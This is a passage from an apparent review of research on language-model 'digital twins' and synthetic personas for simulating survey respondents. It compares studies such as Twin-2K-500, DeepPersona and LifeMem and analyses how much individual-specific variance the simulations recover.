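*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less encouraging result. The team used Twin-2K-500, a collection of people's answers to more than 500 questions, and invited the same people back for 19 new studies. Of these, 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 then answered the new questions as each person's digital twin. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a particular article or how they felt about algorithms that screen job applicants.

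Peng and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the real one:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers for each outcome.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation |
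|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The correlation of 0.080 arises because participants in the same study sometimes saw different versions of a question, which shifted both the human and the simulated answers.)

The hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy, but they did help to tell people apart, raising the variance explained from about 2% to about 4%. Peng and colleagues illustrate how both can happen with two people who have similar demographics and rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Given only demographics, their simulated twins might both answer 3. Given all the data, the twins might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is off by one point in both cases, but the second pair shows which person feels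 less in control.

The researchers also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the original answers, but the results didn't change much. The best result came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness switched off, which reached an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. A summary a tenth as long as the full record performed about as well.

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted people. One is that the twins varied less than the humans on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Another is that they were stereotyped, since a twin given 500 answers was on average closer to a persona based only on demographics (a distance of 0.132) than to the person it simulated (0.252).

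The twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, people with strong political views in either direction, and people who attended religious services much more or less often than average. Part of the gap may be because people with strong views choose the ends of the scale more often, so a cautious guess near the middle misses by more. But the lower accuracy for poorer and less educated people matters for anyone who hopes to use twins to learn about groups that are hard to reach with surveys.

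The twins' answers were also skewed towards certain opinions. They expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. Their answers were also too rational and too well informed. The twins tended to correctly answer factual questions that real participants got wrong.

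Comparing a twin's distance from its human with its distance from a generic persona is a harsher test than it looks. Good predictions based on little information stay near the average, so they resemble one another more than they resemble people's actual answers. The twins may be close to generic personas partly because the 500 answers contain little information about the new outcomes, and not only because the twins fail to use those answers.

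Peng and colleagues have evidence for this. For the outcomes with the most participants, they trained XGBoost, a standard prediction program that doesn't use a language model, on the same 500 answers plus up to 650 people's real responses to the question being predicted. The correlation between its predictions and the responses of people outside the training data stayed below 0.29.

### Why the two studies disagree

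Using interviews and surveys rather than demographics reduced the share of wrong answers in Park's study by nearly a third, from 39.6% to 27.2%. In Peng's study, 500 answers reduced the average error by less than 1%, from 0.254 to 0.252.

The best explanation is how close the new questions were to the source material. When Park and colleagues predicted a person's answer to one General Social Survey question, their survey-based personas contained that person's answers to the rest of the survey. Someone's answer to one abortion question reveals a lot about their answer to the next. The interviews covered work, family, religion and social issues, which are also the survey's main subjects. Peng's twins had to predict responses about news sharing and targeted advertising from personality tests and logic puzzles.

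Two results support this. First, the advantage of real detail disappeared when Park's participants moved from survey questions to economic games, even though the people, the interviews and the model were the same. Second, in both studies ordinary statistics did roughly as well as a language model given the same kind of material. Park and colleagues trained a program of decision trees on demographics and other survey answers, and it got 72.6% of answers right, almost the same as Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys. The equivalent program in Peng's study did poorly, as the twins did. The source material seems to have contained much more about the questions in Park's study than in Peng's.

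The studies also measured different things. Park and colleagues mostly counted exact matches, while Peng's formula gives partial credit, so a safe answer in the middle of the scale never scores very badly. The correlations differ even more. Peng and colleagues point out that they calculated correlations across participants for each question, while the 2024 version of Park's study calculated them across questions for each participant. A correlation across questions can be high even if the simulations don't distinguish between people. In the new version of Park's study, demographic personas correlate at 0.73 with people's Big Five scores, although their error is no lower than if everyone were given the average score.

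But the choice of measure can't explain everything. Park and colleagues also measured personality errors as distances, and those errors fell by more than a quarter when the personas included interviews and surveys. They also ran a version of Peng's test of whether a simulation resembles the person it represents. Demographic personas agreed with a simulation that had no information about anyone 75% of the time, and with the real person 61% of the time. Personas that included interviews and surveys agreed with the no-information simulation 64% of the time, and with the real person 73% of the time.

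The novelty of the questions probably matters as well. The General Social Survey has existed since 1972, and models' training data includes a great deal about its results, whereas Peng's team wrote many of their questions from scratch. Their twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with the preselected option) in a famous experiment, but not in a new one. Familiarity with the survey should help demographic personas too, though, so it can't easily explain the accuracy that interviews add. It may contribute indirectly if a model has learned from published analyses which opinions go together.

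Opus 5.5 is also much newer than any model Peng's team tried. A better model may extract more from the same record, but the results of the economic games suggest that it can't recover information the record lacks.

### What invented detail can do

Interviews are expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Inventing a person's life story costs almost nothing, and several teams have tried it on a large scale.

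Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPPERSONA*, used a model to extract attributes that people revealed about themselves in about 62,000 exchanges with chatbots. The model arranged these in a tree with 8,496 entries, such as "lifestyle → food preference → vegan". To create a persona, the program first draws age, gender, occupation and place from tables, because a model asked to generate these tends to produce the same few kinds of people. The model then generates the person's values, followed by their attitude to life, one to three life events, and then hobbies. Next, the program picks more attributes from the tree. Half are close in meaning to what is already in the persona, three in ten are moderately close, and two in ten are distant, so that the persona also has some surprising features. The model fills these in one at a time, using everything written so far as context. A finished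 persona has about 200 attributes.

The team had these personas answer six questions from the World Values Survey, with 100 simulated people for each of six countries. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how far the answers were from the real national distribution. The statistic is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The average across the six countries was 0.57 when the prompt gave only a nationality, 0.37 with the shorter invented profiles of OpenCharacter, an earlier system, and 0.32 with DeepPersona.

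Invented detail brought the distribution closer to the real one. About four-fifths of the gain came from using an ordinary invented profile, and the rest came from increasing the detail to 200 attributes. The remaining distance is large, since 100 randomly chosen real people would typically score below 0.1.

More detail didn't always help, either. In a separate test, one model gave the personas personalised advice and another rated it. The ratings peaked at 200 to 250 attributes and fell at 300. The team also compared the personas with real Big Five answers from three countries, but that result needs checking because the figures for Argentina and India are almost identical, to the third decimal place, for all three methods.

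Another approach is to invent the whole interview. Anthology, a method that Suhong Moon and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model make up an interviewee's answers to questions from the American Voices Project, the same script that Park's participants answered. It uses a base model, one that hasn't been trained as an assistant. A model then estimates each narrator's age, race, education and other traits from the life story, and the researcher picks stories so that the group's demographics match a real population. This reverses the usual order, in which the demographic labels come before the story.

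In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) built a public website around this method, with 35,000 ready-made life stories. They compared the method with demographic lists on three Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how far the simulated answers were from the real ones for the best version of each method (lower is better).

| Survey topic | Demographic list | Invented life story | Human reference |
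|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and food issues | 0.235 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Politics | 0.346 | 0.218 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.081 |

The life stories closed between 41% and 50% of the gap and made the correlations between answers more realistic. In a second test, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted which captions for *New Yorker* cartoons readers had preferred. A majority of its simulated readers chose the winner in 29 of 49 contests when given life stories and in 25 when given demographics. That difference is small, but the average share of simulated votes for the winner also rose, from 52.0% with demographics to 59.8% with life stories.

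These gains apply only to groups. An invented story gives the model a reason to depart from its usual answer, and different stories lead to different departures, so the group's answers become more varied, though not necessarily in the right direction. Li and colleagues, who also had a model write life stories in stages, found that simulated votes for US president moved further towards the Democrats the more of the persona the model had written.

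Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, make the strongest claim that more detail helps. They start from census data, have a model add life experiences, interests and habits, and give each persona a Big Five test. They also use profiles of fictional characters from Wikidata. They report that as the profiles became more detailed and realistic, the simulated personalities became more stable and easier to tell apart, and their average traits at different ages followed the human pattern more closely, though each addition helped less than the one before. They call this a scaling law, after the regular improvements language models show as they grow, and expect it to remove the known weaknesses of simulated personality over time.

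Stability and distinctness are weak evidence of realism, because a caricature is also stable and easy to recognise, whereas Park's participants changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks. The comparison with human age patterns is a better test because it uses data from real people, but it tests only averages, not the variety among people of the same age. Bai and colleagues avoid the stricter statistical checks that psychologists use, arguing that every current model would fail them, so the checks couldn't show progress. That is a fair reason to use a more forgiving measure while developing a method, but it doesn't justify trusting the method in a study.

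### Do richer personas collapse into one another?

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, by a team mostly at Adobe, reports that personas became more alike as they gained attributes. The paper calls this "persona manifold collapse".

The researchers began with personas that contained only age and gender, then added education, decision style (such as analytical or risk-seeking) and background, one at a time. The models answered 72 questions as each persona. The questions covered advertising, websites and the persona's own life. While a model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. The researchers averaged the hidden states from the last layer over all of a persona's answers, which gave one point per persona in a high-dimensional space. They then measured the average distance between these points.

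| Attributes in the persona | Qwen 72B, base | Qwen 72B, assistant | Llama 3.2 90B, base | Llama 3.2 90B, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender | 9.13 | 14.38 | 8.23 | 14.19 |
| + education | 7.13 | 7.55 | 7.11 | 7.89 |
| + decision style | 6.89 | 6.33 | 6.78 | 7.17 |
| + background | 5.97 | 5.90 | 5.82 | 6.43 |

The main result is the fall from 14.38 to 5.90, or 59%. However, a caption in the paper that cites the same data gives 9.79 for the fourth level and 5.41 for a fifth. The data contain only four levels, and neither number appears in them. Both versions show a fall.

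The table also shows that, with all five attributes, personas from the base and assistant versions of Qwen are about equally spread out. The assistant version's spread falls further because its personas start much further apart when described only by age and gender. This gives a different impression from the paper's conclusion that assistant training makes the collapse worse.

The distance between personas can shrink even if the model loses no information. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a persona's point is the average of k parts, one per attribute, and that any two personas differ about equally in each part. The typical distance between personas is then proportional to 1/√k. Going from two attributes to five would reduce it by 1 − √(2/5), or about 37%, even if the model used every attribute perfectly. The distances for the base models in the table fell by 35% and 29%. Averaging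 alone could therefore explain all of the base models' contraction, but only part of the assistants' contraction.

This explanation also fits the study's finding that the distances didn't shrink steadily when the researchers described the same attributes at greater length, from 12 tokens to more than 2,000. More words about the same facts don't dilute any of them. The personas also consisted of stock paragraphs, so everyone with a bachelor's degree got the same sentences about analytical skills. Each added attribute gave many personas another block of identical text.

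A more basic problem with using these distances to measure behaviour is that they include no human data, so they can't show whether a large distance is better than a small one. Real men and women of different ages give largely overlapping answers to most survey questions, and models tend to exaggerate differences between groups, as the comparisons of political and class labels showed. Personas that contain only age and gender may therefore be far apart because they are stereotypes, and some reduction in distance could be an improvement.

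The study also tests behaviour, but most of these tests don't compare simple personas with rich ones. In one, the researchers picked pairs of groups that disagree strongly in real surveys and checked whether the simulated groups also disagreed. The correlations were poor, ranging from −0.37 to 0.30 depending on the model and task. This shows that personas with up to four demographic attributes fail to reproduce real disagreements, but it doesn't show that simpler personas would do better.

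The study's direct comparison of simple and detailed personas is a marketing test in which simulated people predicted whether the response to an email or a company's tweet would exceed a threshold. For emails, personas with only age and gender were right 70% of the time, compared with 59% for detailed customer profiles generated by GPT-5.2. For tweets, the simple personas were right about 62% of the time and the detailed ones between 47% and 54%. This is the study's best evidence against detailed personas, but the two sets differ in more than detail. The customer profiles describe the buyers a company would most like to have, such as a gallery owner who collects high jewellery, while people who react to a tweet are a much broader group. Averaging over ordinary men and women of various ages might work better simply because they are closer to the actual audience.

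When the researchers added more than a thousand tokens of text to the same personas, the personas' agreement with human moral judgements hardly changed. The best persona went from 0.82 to 0.78, and one of the worst went from 0.46 to 0.50. This suggests that elaborating on known facts without adding new ones doesn't help much, and it is stronger evidence for that than the hidden states are.

### Which details help

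If relevance matters more than length, a builder needs a way to find the relevant facts. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, using real answers from four surveys in the United States and Germany and six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The study used the ten questions from each survey on which people disagreed most and the ten on which they agreed most. Every persona contained five facts about a real respondent, and only the method of choosing those facts changed.

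Personas worked better on the questions that divided people, while models without a persona did better on the questions where people agreed. This is probably because a model's default answer tends to be the majority's. If 95% of people give the same answer, a persona can improve the prediction for only the other 5%, and it might push the model away from the right answer for the rest. If people are split evenly, the default answer is wrong for half of them, so a persona can improve many more predictions. Earlier studies of how people label texts found that personas worked better where people agreed, so the pattern may not hold outside surveys.

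The simplest way to choose the five facts worked best. The researchers calculated which other survey answers correlated most strongly with the answer they wanted to predict, and used the top five. This beat asking the language model which facts would be most useful. The models' choices were also inconsistent. Even Llama 3.3 70B, the most consistent, chose its most frequent attribute for a question in only 58% of repeated attempts.

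Fröhling and colleagues cite two other studies in which more detail did not improve results. In one, a model given a person's three past opinions closest to the new question did as well as one given their demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions. In the other, which used tasks with correct answers, irrelevant facts such as a favourite colour lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points.

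The study measured only how well the overall distribution of answers matched real people's, and every persona had exactly five facts, so it can't show whether ten or fifty would have been better. The winning method is also awkward to use, because a researcher needs real people's answers to a question, or to a very similar one, to calculate which facts correlate with those answers.

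## How much of what is particular to one person do these simulations recover?

Choosing the right five facts can bring a simulated population closer to the real one without distinguishing one respondent from another. To test whether simulations can tell people apart, Ahn and colleagues reanalysed predictions about real individuals from four public datasets. Two of them, Twin-2K-500 and the later Megastudy, share a pool of participants. In the Megastudy, Peng and colleagues tested digital twins on a set of new studies. The third dataset is the American National Election Studies (ANES), a political survey whose 2016 answers GPT-3 had predicted. The fourth, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments. Its predictions come from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40.

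### Splitting an answer into four parts

Ahn and colleagues split a person's deviation from the item mean into three parts, so that

answer = item mean + person's average deviation + question-specific deviation + noise.

A person's average deviation is how much higher or lower they answer than other people, averaged across all the questions. The question-specific deviation is the rest of their stable difference from other people on a given question. Noise is the part of an answer that changes when the person answers the same question again.

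Suppose Joan, Petra and a colleague called Ravi rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how willing they are to book a holiday on credit, lend a friend a month's pay, and pay more tax for better schools. They do this twice, a month apart. The numbers are invented.

| Person and question | First answer | Second answer | Item mean | Person's average deviation | Question-specific deviation | Noise in first answer |
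|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan, holiday | 80 | 70 | 50 | +5 | +20 | +5 |
| Joan, loan | 40 | 20 | 40 | +5 | −15 | +10 |
| Joan, tax | 45 | 75 | 60 | +5 | −5 | −15 |
| Petra, holiday | 30 | 20 | 50 | −5 | −20 | +5 |
| Petra, loan | 25 | 55 | 40 | −5 | +5 | −15 |
| Petra, tax | 80 | 60 | 60 | −5 | +15 | +10 |
| Ravi, holiday | 40 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Ravi, loan | 55 | 45 | 40 | 0 | +10 | +5 |
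| Ravi, tax | 55 | 45 | 60 | 0 | −10 | +5 |

Joan's two answers about the holiday average 75, which is 25 above the item mean. Her stable deviations on the three questions are +25, −10 and 0, so her average deviation is +5. The other +20 of her holiday deviation is specific to holidays on credit. Her first answer was 80, so it contained +5 of noise.

The squares of the numbers in the last three columns add up to 150, 1,500 and 850, respectively. The person's average deviation therefore makes up 6% of the variation around the item means, the question-specific part 60%, and noise 34%. Noise doesn't cancel this neatly in real data, so Ahn and colleagues fit a statistical model that estimates the three shares over thousands of answers without splitting any single answer into its three parts.

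The person's average deviation doesn't measure personality traits. Extraversion, for example, would raise someone's answer about parties and lower their answer about quiet evenings, so both effects would count as question-specific. Some of the average deviation may just reflect a habit of ticking the high end of the scale.

### Why the average answer scores so well

A simulator that answered 50, 40 and 60 for everyone in the table would miss the first set of answers by 14 points on average. Its accuracy would be 86 on a scale where 100 is perfect, even though none of its answers would be specific to Joan, Petra or Ravi.

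Ahn and colleagues therefore use a second score, the de-meaned R². They subtract each question's human item mean from both the real answers and the simulated ones, and then square the correlation between the two sets of deviations:

de-meaned R² = [corr(real answer − item mean, simulated answer − item mean)]².

A simulator that gives everyone the item mean now gets no credit, because it predicts a deviation of zero for each person. The score is lenient about size, since predicted deviations that are all half as large as the real ones still count as perfect. The table compares both scores. The "average answer" for each person is the mean of the other participants' answers, so no one's own answer is used to predict it.

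| Dataset and model | Accuracy of the simulation | Accuracy of the average answer | De-meaned R² of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, trained Qwen | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate than the simulation in all four datasets. In Twin-2K-500, people's own repeated answers had an accuracy of 81.6. The simulation reached 89% of that figure, and the average answer reached 93%.

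The simulations contain some information about individuals. When the researchers reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times, the de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.04%, compared with 4.4% when each prediction was matched to the right person.

The average answer has an advantage as a predictor because calculating it requires human answers to the same question. Researchers often simulate people because they don't have those answers, so a simulation can be useful even if it predicts less accurately than the average. But an accuracy of 75 is no evidence that the simulation captures anything about the individual. The low de-meaned R² is harder to discount. GPT-4.1's misjudged averages explain only a little of it, since measuring the model's deviations from its own averages raises the Megastudy figure only to 5.7%.

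A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how a simulation with real information about people can still do worse than one with none. If its averages are right, then

squared error ÷ human variance = 1 + k² − 2kr,

where k is the spread of its answers relative to people's and r is the correlation between its deviations and theirs. The average answer has no spread, so k = 0 and the result is 1. A simulation beats that only if k is less than 2r. In the Megastudy, k was typically 0.63 and r about 0.24 (the square root of 5.7%), which gives roughly 1.10. GPT-4.1 would make about 10% more squared error than the average answer, because it moves people further from the average than its knowledge of them justifies. Shrinking its deviations to about two-fifths of their size would bring the result down to 0.94.

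The same formula shows why making the answers more varied can worsen individual predictions. A simulation that matches the human spread exactly (k = 1) needs a correlation above 0.5, or an R² above 25%, to beat the average answer, and none of the four came close to that.

Simulations that tell people apart well can still get the group result wrong. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* includes an experiment on proportion dominance, the tendency to judge a rescue by the share of lives saved instead of the number. The twins distinguished between respondents better in this experiment than in any other Twin-2K-500 experiment tested, but the simulated effect ran in the wrong direction.

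### How much there is to recover

People's deviations are partly noise, which nobody could predict. Twin-2K-500 can be used to estimate how much is noise, because participants answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable. This is the retest ceiling, the highest de-meaned R² that any predictor could be expected to reach. GPT-4.1-mini's 5.3% is about 9% of that ceiling.

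Of the 61.2 points, 54.8 were question-specific and 6.4 came from people's average deviations. So the stable part of a person's answers is mostly their opinion on particular questions, not a general tendency to answer high or low. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the general part but only a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers recovered 88% of the general part and 58% of the question-specific part. These figures are below 100% because the earlier answers contain noise too, as when Petra rated the loan 25 and then 55.

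The ceiling may be slightly too high, because some people may have repeated an answer they remembered, which would make their opinions look more stable than they are. But some of the noise may be a sensible reaction to something that changed during the month. Neither possibility could plausibly close the gap between 5% and 61%.

How much the simulations recovered varied greatly with the subject of the question. The next table shows recovery for each set of questions, in percentage points of the variance in deviations within that set.

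| Questions | Question-specific part | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Guesses at public support for those policies | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The model recovered about a quarter of what was particular to people's own views on policy, but about 1% on the 29 other questions, although those answers were nearly as individual. The pattern was similar in ANES, where GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the deviations in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 5% in political interest and 0.05% in patriotism. The overall result for ANES, 10.8%, was the best of the four, but it comes mainly from ideology and party identification, which other political facts about a person largely predict.

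### Richer personas and other models

The Megastudy compared four versions of the same persona using one model, GPT-4.1 with randomness switched off. The last two columns again show percentage points of the variance in deviations. They come from separate calculations, so they don't add up to the de-meaned R².

| Persona | De-meaned R² | Recovered from people's average deviations | Recovered from question-specific deviations |
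|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.10% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Demographics | 2.19% | 0.00 | 3.11 |
| Psychological summary | 2.50% | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Full record | 4.44% | 1.55 | 4.31 |

The hundreds of extra answers in the full record helped, doubling the score from demographics alone. But demographics alone recovered 3.11 of the 4.31 question-specific points. Much of the longer record's benefit came from better estimating whether someone generally answers high or low. The Megastudy asked its questions only once, so its ceiling is an estimate. If its answers are as stable as those in Twin-2K-500, the full record recovered 9% of the question-specific part.

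Changing the model made little difference. With the full record, GPT-5 scored 2.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.1% and DeepSeek 3.4%, compared with 3.1% for GPT-4.1 at its normal level of randomness. That setting makes the comparison fair because random variation in the answers lowers the score. On Twin-2K-500, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the untrained alternatives, at 6.2%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a late-2026 model might do better with the same records.

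### What fine-tuning did

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples, in this case people's real survey answers. This might teach a model both how much people differ and in what ways. Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after fine-tuning on two datasets.

| | Megastudy, before → after | Twin-2K-500, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.58 → 0.72 |
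| Question-specific points recovered | 4.31 → 1.71 | 5.67 → 0.52 |
| Correlation between simulated and human item means | 0.77 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |
| Average distance from the human item mean, in points | 8.6 → 20.3 | 11.5 → 11.8 |

The trained models gave more varied answers, but most of the added variety did not match how the real individuals differed from one another. The training would have looked successful to a researcher who checked only the spread of answers in the Megastudy.

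The item means also got worse, so this particular training may have damaged the model. But less accurate means can't be the whole explanation. A second version of the trained GPT-4.1, which had to answer in a fixed data format, kept its item means nearly as accurate as before, yet its de-meaned R² was still only 1.9%, compared with 3.1% for the untrained model at a similar level of randomness.

SocSci210 suggests that training a model on people's answers helps it with the questions in the training data but not with new ones. One version of its model scored 7.6% on the experiments it had trained on, some of which it may have memorised, and 0.7% on the 40 it had never seen. The version in the main comparison scored 3.7% and 1.8% on the same two sets. GPT-4o-mini, which had trained on none of the experiments, scored 1.5% and 1.8%.

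That fits the success of fine-tuning in Park and colleagues' interview study, where the training data included other participants' answers to the test questions.

### Missing from the record, or missed by the model?

A twin might recover little because the record contains nothing relevant, or because the model fails to identify what is relevant. The gap between policy questions and other questions fits both explanations. The records may contain more information that bears on policy, or the model may better capture how political opinions correlate.

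To see how much information the records contain, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact in a record a weight and keeps the weights small to limit the influence of chance patterns. For each question, they fitted the weights to some participants' records and answers, then predicted the deviations of other participants. The de-meaned R² was 9.0% in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the language models.

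The regression has an advantage over the language model because it is fitted to the answers that hundreds of people with known records gave to the same question it has to predict. The language model must infer from general knowledge how, say, patience relates to a question about targeted advertising. Park and colleagues measured how much such examples matter. Their decision-tree program, which also learned from other people's answers, was right 57.6% of the time after 25 examples per question, 69.8% after 200 and 72.6% after 841. With 25 examples it did worse than giving everyone the most common answer.

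The regression shows that the records contain usable information that the language models missed. In Twin-2K-500, it recovered nearly three times as much as GPT-4.1-mini, but still only a quarter of the retest ceiling. The rest might be in the records in a form that a weighted sum can't capture, or the records might not contain it. The decision trees that Peng and colleagues trained on the Megastudy can combine facts in more complicated ways, but they didn't do much better. That makes missing information the likelier explanation for a large part of the gap, though it isn't proof, because a few hundred examples may be too few to learn complicated patterns.

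### Do interviews beat the average answer?

The November 2026 version of the interview study compares its simulations with an average answer. Ahn and colleagues count the study among those that never made this comparison, which was true of the 2024 version. On the General Social Survey, demographic personas barely beat the sample's most common answer, while personas built from interviews and surveys beat it by 13.5 points.

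Park and colleagues also tried predicting each person's answers from the most common answers in the 2022 public survey, which a researcher could have looked up before recruiting anyone. On the 132 questions available for this comparison, this method was right 56.3% of the time, against 71.8% for the simulations that used interviews and surveys.

These simulations recover something particular to the person. For 200 participants, the researchers had the model assign a probability to each possible answer. They rated these probabilities with a Brier skill score, which is 0 if they are only as accurate as giving everyone the sample's overall distribution of answers, and 1 if they are perfect. Demographic personas scored 0.03, interviews 0.21, and interviews with surveys 0.28.

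Neither study reports a de-meaned R² for the interview-based simulations, but a rough comparison is possible. If noise is unpredictable, the share of the stable differences between people that a simulation recovers is approximately

share = (correlation with people's answers)² ÷ retest correlation.

The last column below is an inference from the published correlations, not a result that either team reports.

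| Simulation | Correlation with people's answers | Retest correlation | Implied share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview and survey, opinion scales | 0.64 | 0.76 | 54% |
| Interview and survey, yes/no questions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Interview and survey, economic games | 0.11 | 0.44 | 3% |
| Twin-2K-500 digital twins | 0.23 | 0.61 | 9% |

The first two rows make the simulations look somewhat better than they are, because they use a type of correlation that estimates the opinions underlying the tick-box answers. This usually comes out higher than a correlation between the answers themselves, but the difference between 54% and 9% is too large for the type of correlation to explain.

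The low share for the economic games, like GPT-4.1-mini's poor results outside policy questions, again suggests that what matters most is whether the record contains something close to the answer. (Demographic personas had seemed to do better than interviews in the games, but that correlation ran across each person's five choices and mostly rewarded knowing which games draw larger sums. Within each game, demographic personas scored 0.04 and interviews 0.11.)

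The interview study's use of a newer model, Opus 5.5, can't explain most of the difference. Park and colleagues first built their simulations with GPT-4o, which is older than the GPT-4.1 used for the twins. Opus 5.5 was at most 4.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o on the General Social Survey, so GPT-4o with an interview was still over five points more accurate than predicting the most common answer.

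## What does a memory of life events over many years add?

Most of the records used to build digital twins describe people as they are now. Interview transcripts cover the past, but only as someone recalls it in one sitting. A longitudinal memory is a dated record of what happened to a person over years, which the simulation can use and update.

Suppose Joan and Petra each have three months' pay in the bank. Five years ago Joan had a year's pay and has been spending it since, while Petra had nothing and has saved a little every month. A profile gives the same amount for both, but a memory of those years would show why Joan may feel poor and Petra safe. A memory with dates also shows the order of events, such as whether someone's debts began before or after they lost a job. It shows how often something has happened, and nine bad winters may affect a person differently from one. It can also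 reveal turning points, such as a divorce after which someone's answers never return to what they were.

*The Book of Life approach* (2025) proposes writing people's records out as text for language models to read, because it is hard to turn something as rich as a life history into a row of numbers. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter model on life events written as text in *LifeSentence*. They suspect that ordinary statistical methods predict lives poorly partly because they ignore the order of events.

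### How LifeMem works

LifeMem, the system built by Hexi Wang and colleagues, uses data from Understanding Society, a panel study that has interviewed members of UK households about once a year since 2009. The team took fifteen rounds of interviews, called waves, and randomly sampled 100 of the 14,104 people who appear in all of them.

They used answers to background questions, such as marital status, to write each person's profile. Another 37 to 89 questions per wave supplied the "life events", and 11 to 64 more were kept out of the memory for use as the test. Some of the "events" are not events in the usual sense, such as whether people have friends or family round for a drink or meal at least once a month. The record also starts only at the first wave. Petra would have been 19 in 2009, so a panel like this would cover her whole working life but not the loss of her parents' home, unless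 somebody asked her about it later.

GPT-3.5 rewrites each answer as a sentence such as "You have never had trouble falling asleep or staying asleep", and LifeMem stores the sentence with its wave. When the model has to answer a question q in wave t, the program scores every stored event m from wave τ:

score(q, m) = similarity(q, m) × exp(−0.105 × (t − τ)).

Each event's score depends on how close it is in meaning to the question, and falls by about 10% with every wave since the event. The five highest-scoring events go into the prompt along with the profile. An event from ten waves ago keeps only 35% of its score, so it has to be nearly three times as similar to the question as a current event to score as high. This suits questions about daily life, but it makes old turning points less likely to be included.

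LifeMem also trains a small add-on to the model for each person, called a LoRA adapter. The model's own weights W₀ stay as they are, and the adapter adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices that contain far fewer numbers than W₀, r = 8 sets how thin they are, and α = 16 sets the strength of the correction. After each wave, the adapter trains on that person's new events. It learns to answer the original survey questions as the person did and to restate each event in the first person ("I have never had trouble..."). To keep new events from overwriting old ones, the program mixes in up to four earlier events from the same person, at half weight, and penalises large changes to the adapter. This is called replay. The model then answers the wave's test questions, and the adapter carries over to the next wave.

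### The test on 100 people

The researchers tested LifeMem with Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, all small open models, with randomness switched off. Their main measure, KL divergence, compares the share p(y) of real people who chose each answer y with the simulated share q(y):

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) ÷ q(y)].

| What the model has | Llama | Ministral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 15.37 | 15.49 | 16.00 |
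| Profile | 7.15 | 6.83 | 5.32 |
| Profile and five events from other people's lives | 5.57 | 4.73 | 3.78 |
| Profile and five of the person's own events | 5.09 | 3.85 | 3.42 |
| Profile and the person's adapter | 4.76 | 2.44 | 3.28 |
| LifeMem (profile, own events and adapter) | 3.45 | 1.97 | 2.69 |

LifeMem roughly halves the divergence left by a static profile, and reduces it by more than half with Ministral. Its advantage also held when results were averaged over three different samples of 100 people.

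These numbers depend heavily on whether anyone in the simulated group picks an unpopular answer. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add a billionth of a person to every option. Suppose 70 of 100 real people say yes and 30 say no. If all 100 simulated people say yes, the divergence is about 7.0 (using natural logarithms). If one of them switches to no, it drops to 0.8. A method can therefore greatly improve its score by making a few simulated people differ from the rest, even if they are the wrong people.

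### How much do other people's memories achieve?

The third row of the table shows how well a model does with other people's memories. The prompt is the same as for a person's own events, except that the program picks five events at random from other respondents, and there is no adapter. Using these events gives 43% of LifeMem's improvement over the profile with both Llama and Ministral, and 58% with Qwen. This is probably because any five events make the prompts differ from one another, so the answers vary more.

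Replacing the strangers' events with the person's own adds another 13% to 18% of the improvement. This share is only 7% to 9% with the heavier search program used in the main comparison. The adapter accounts for the remaining 28% to 44%.

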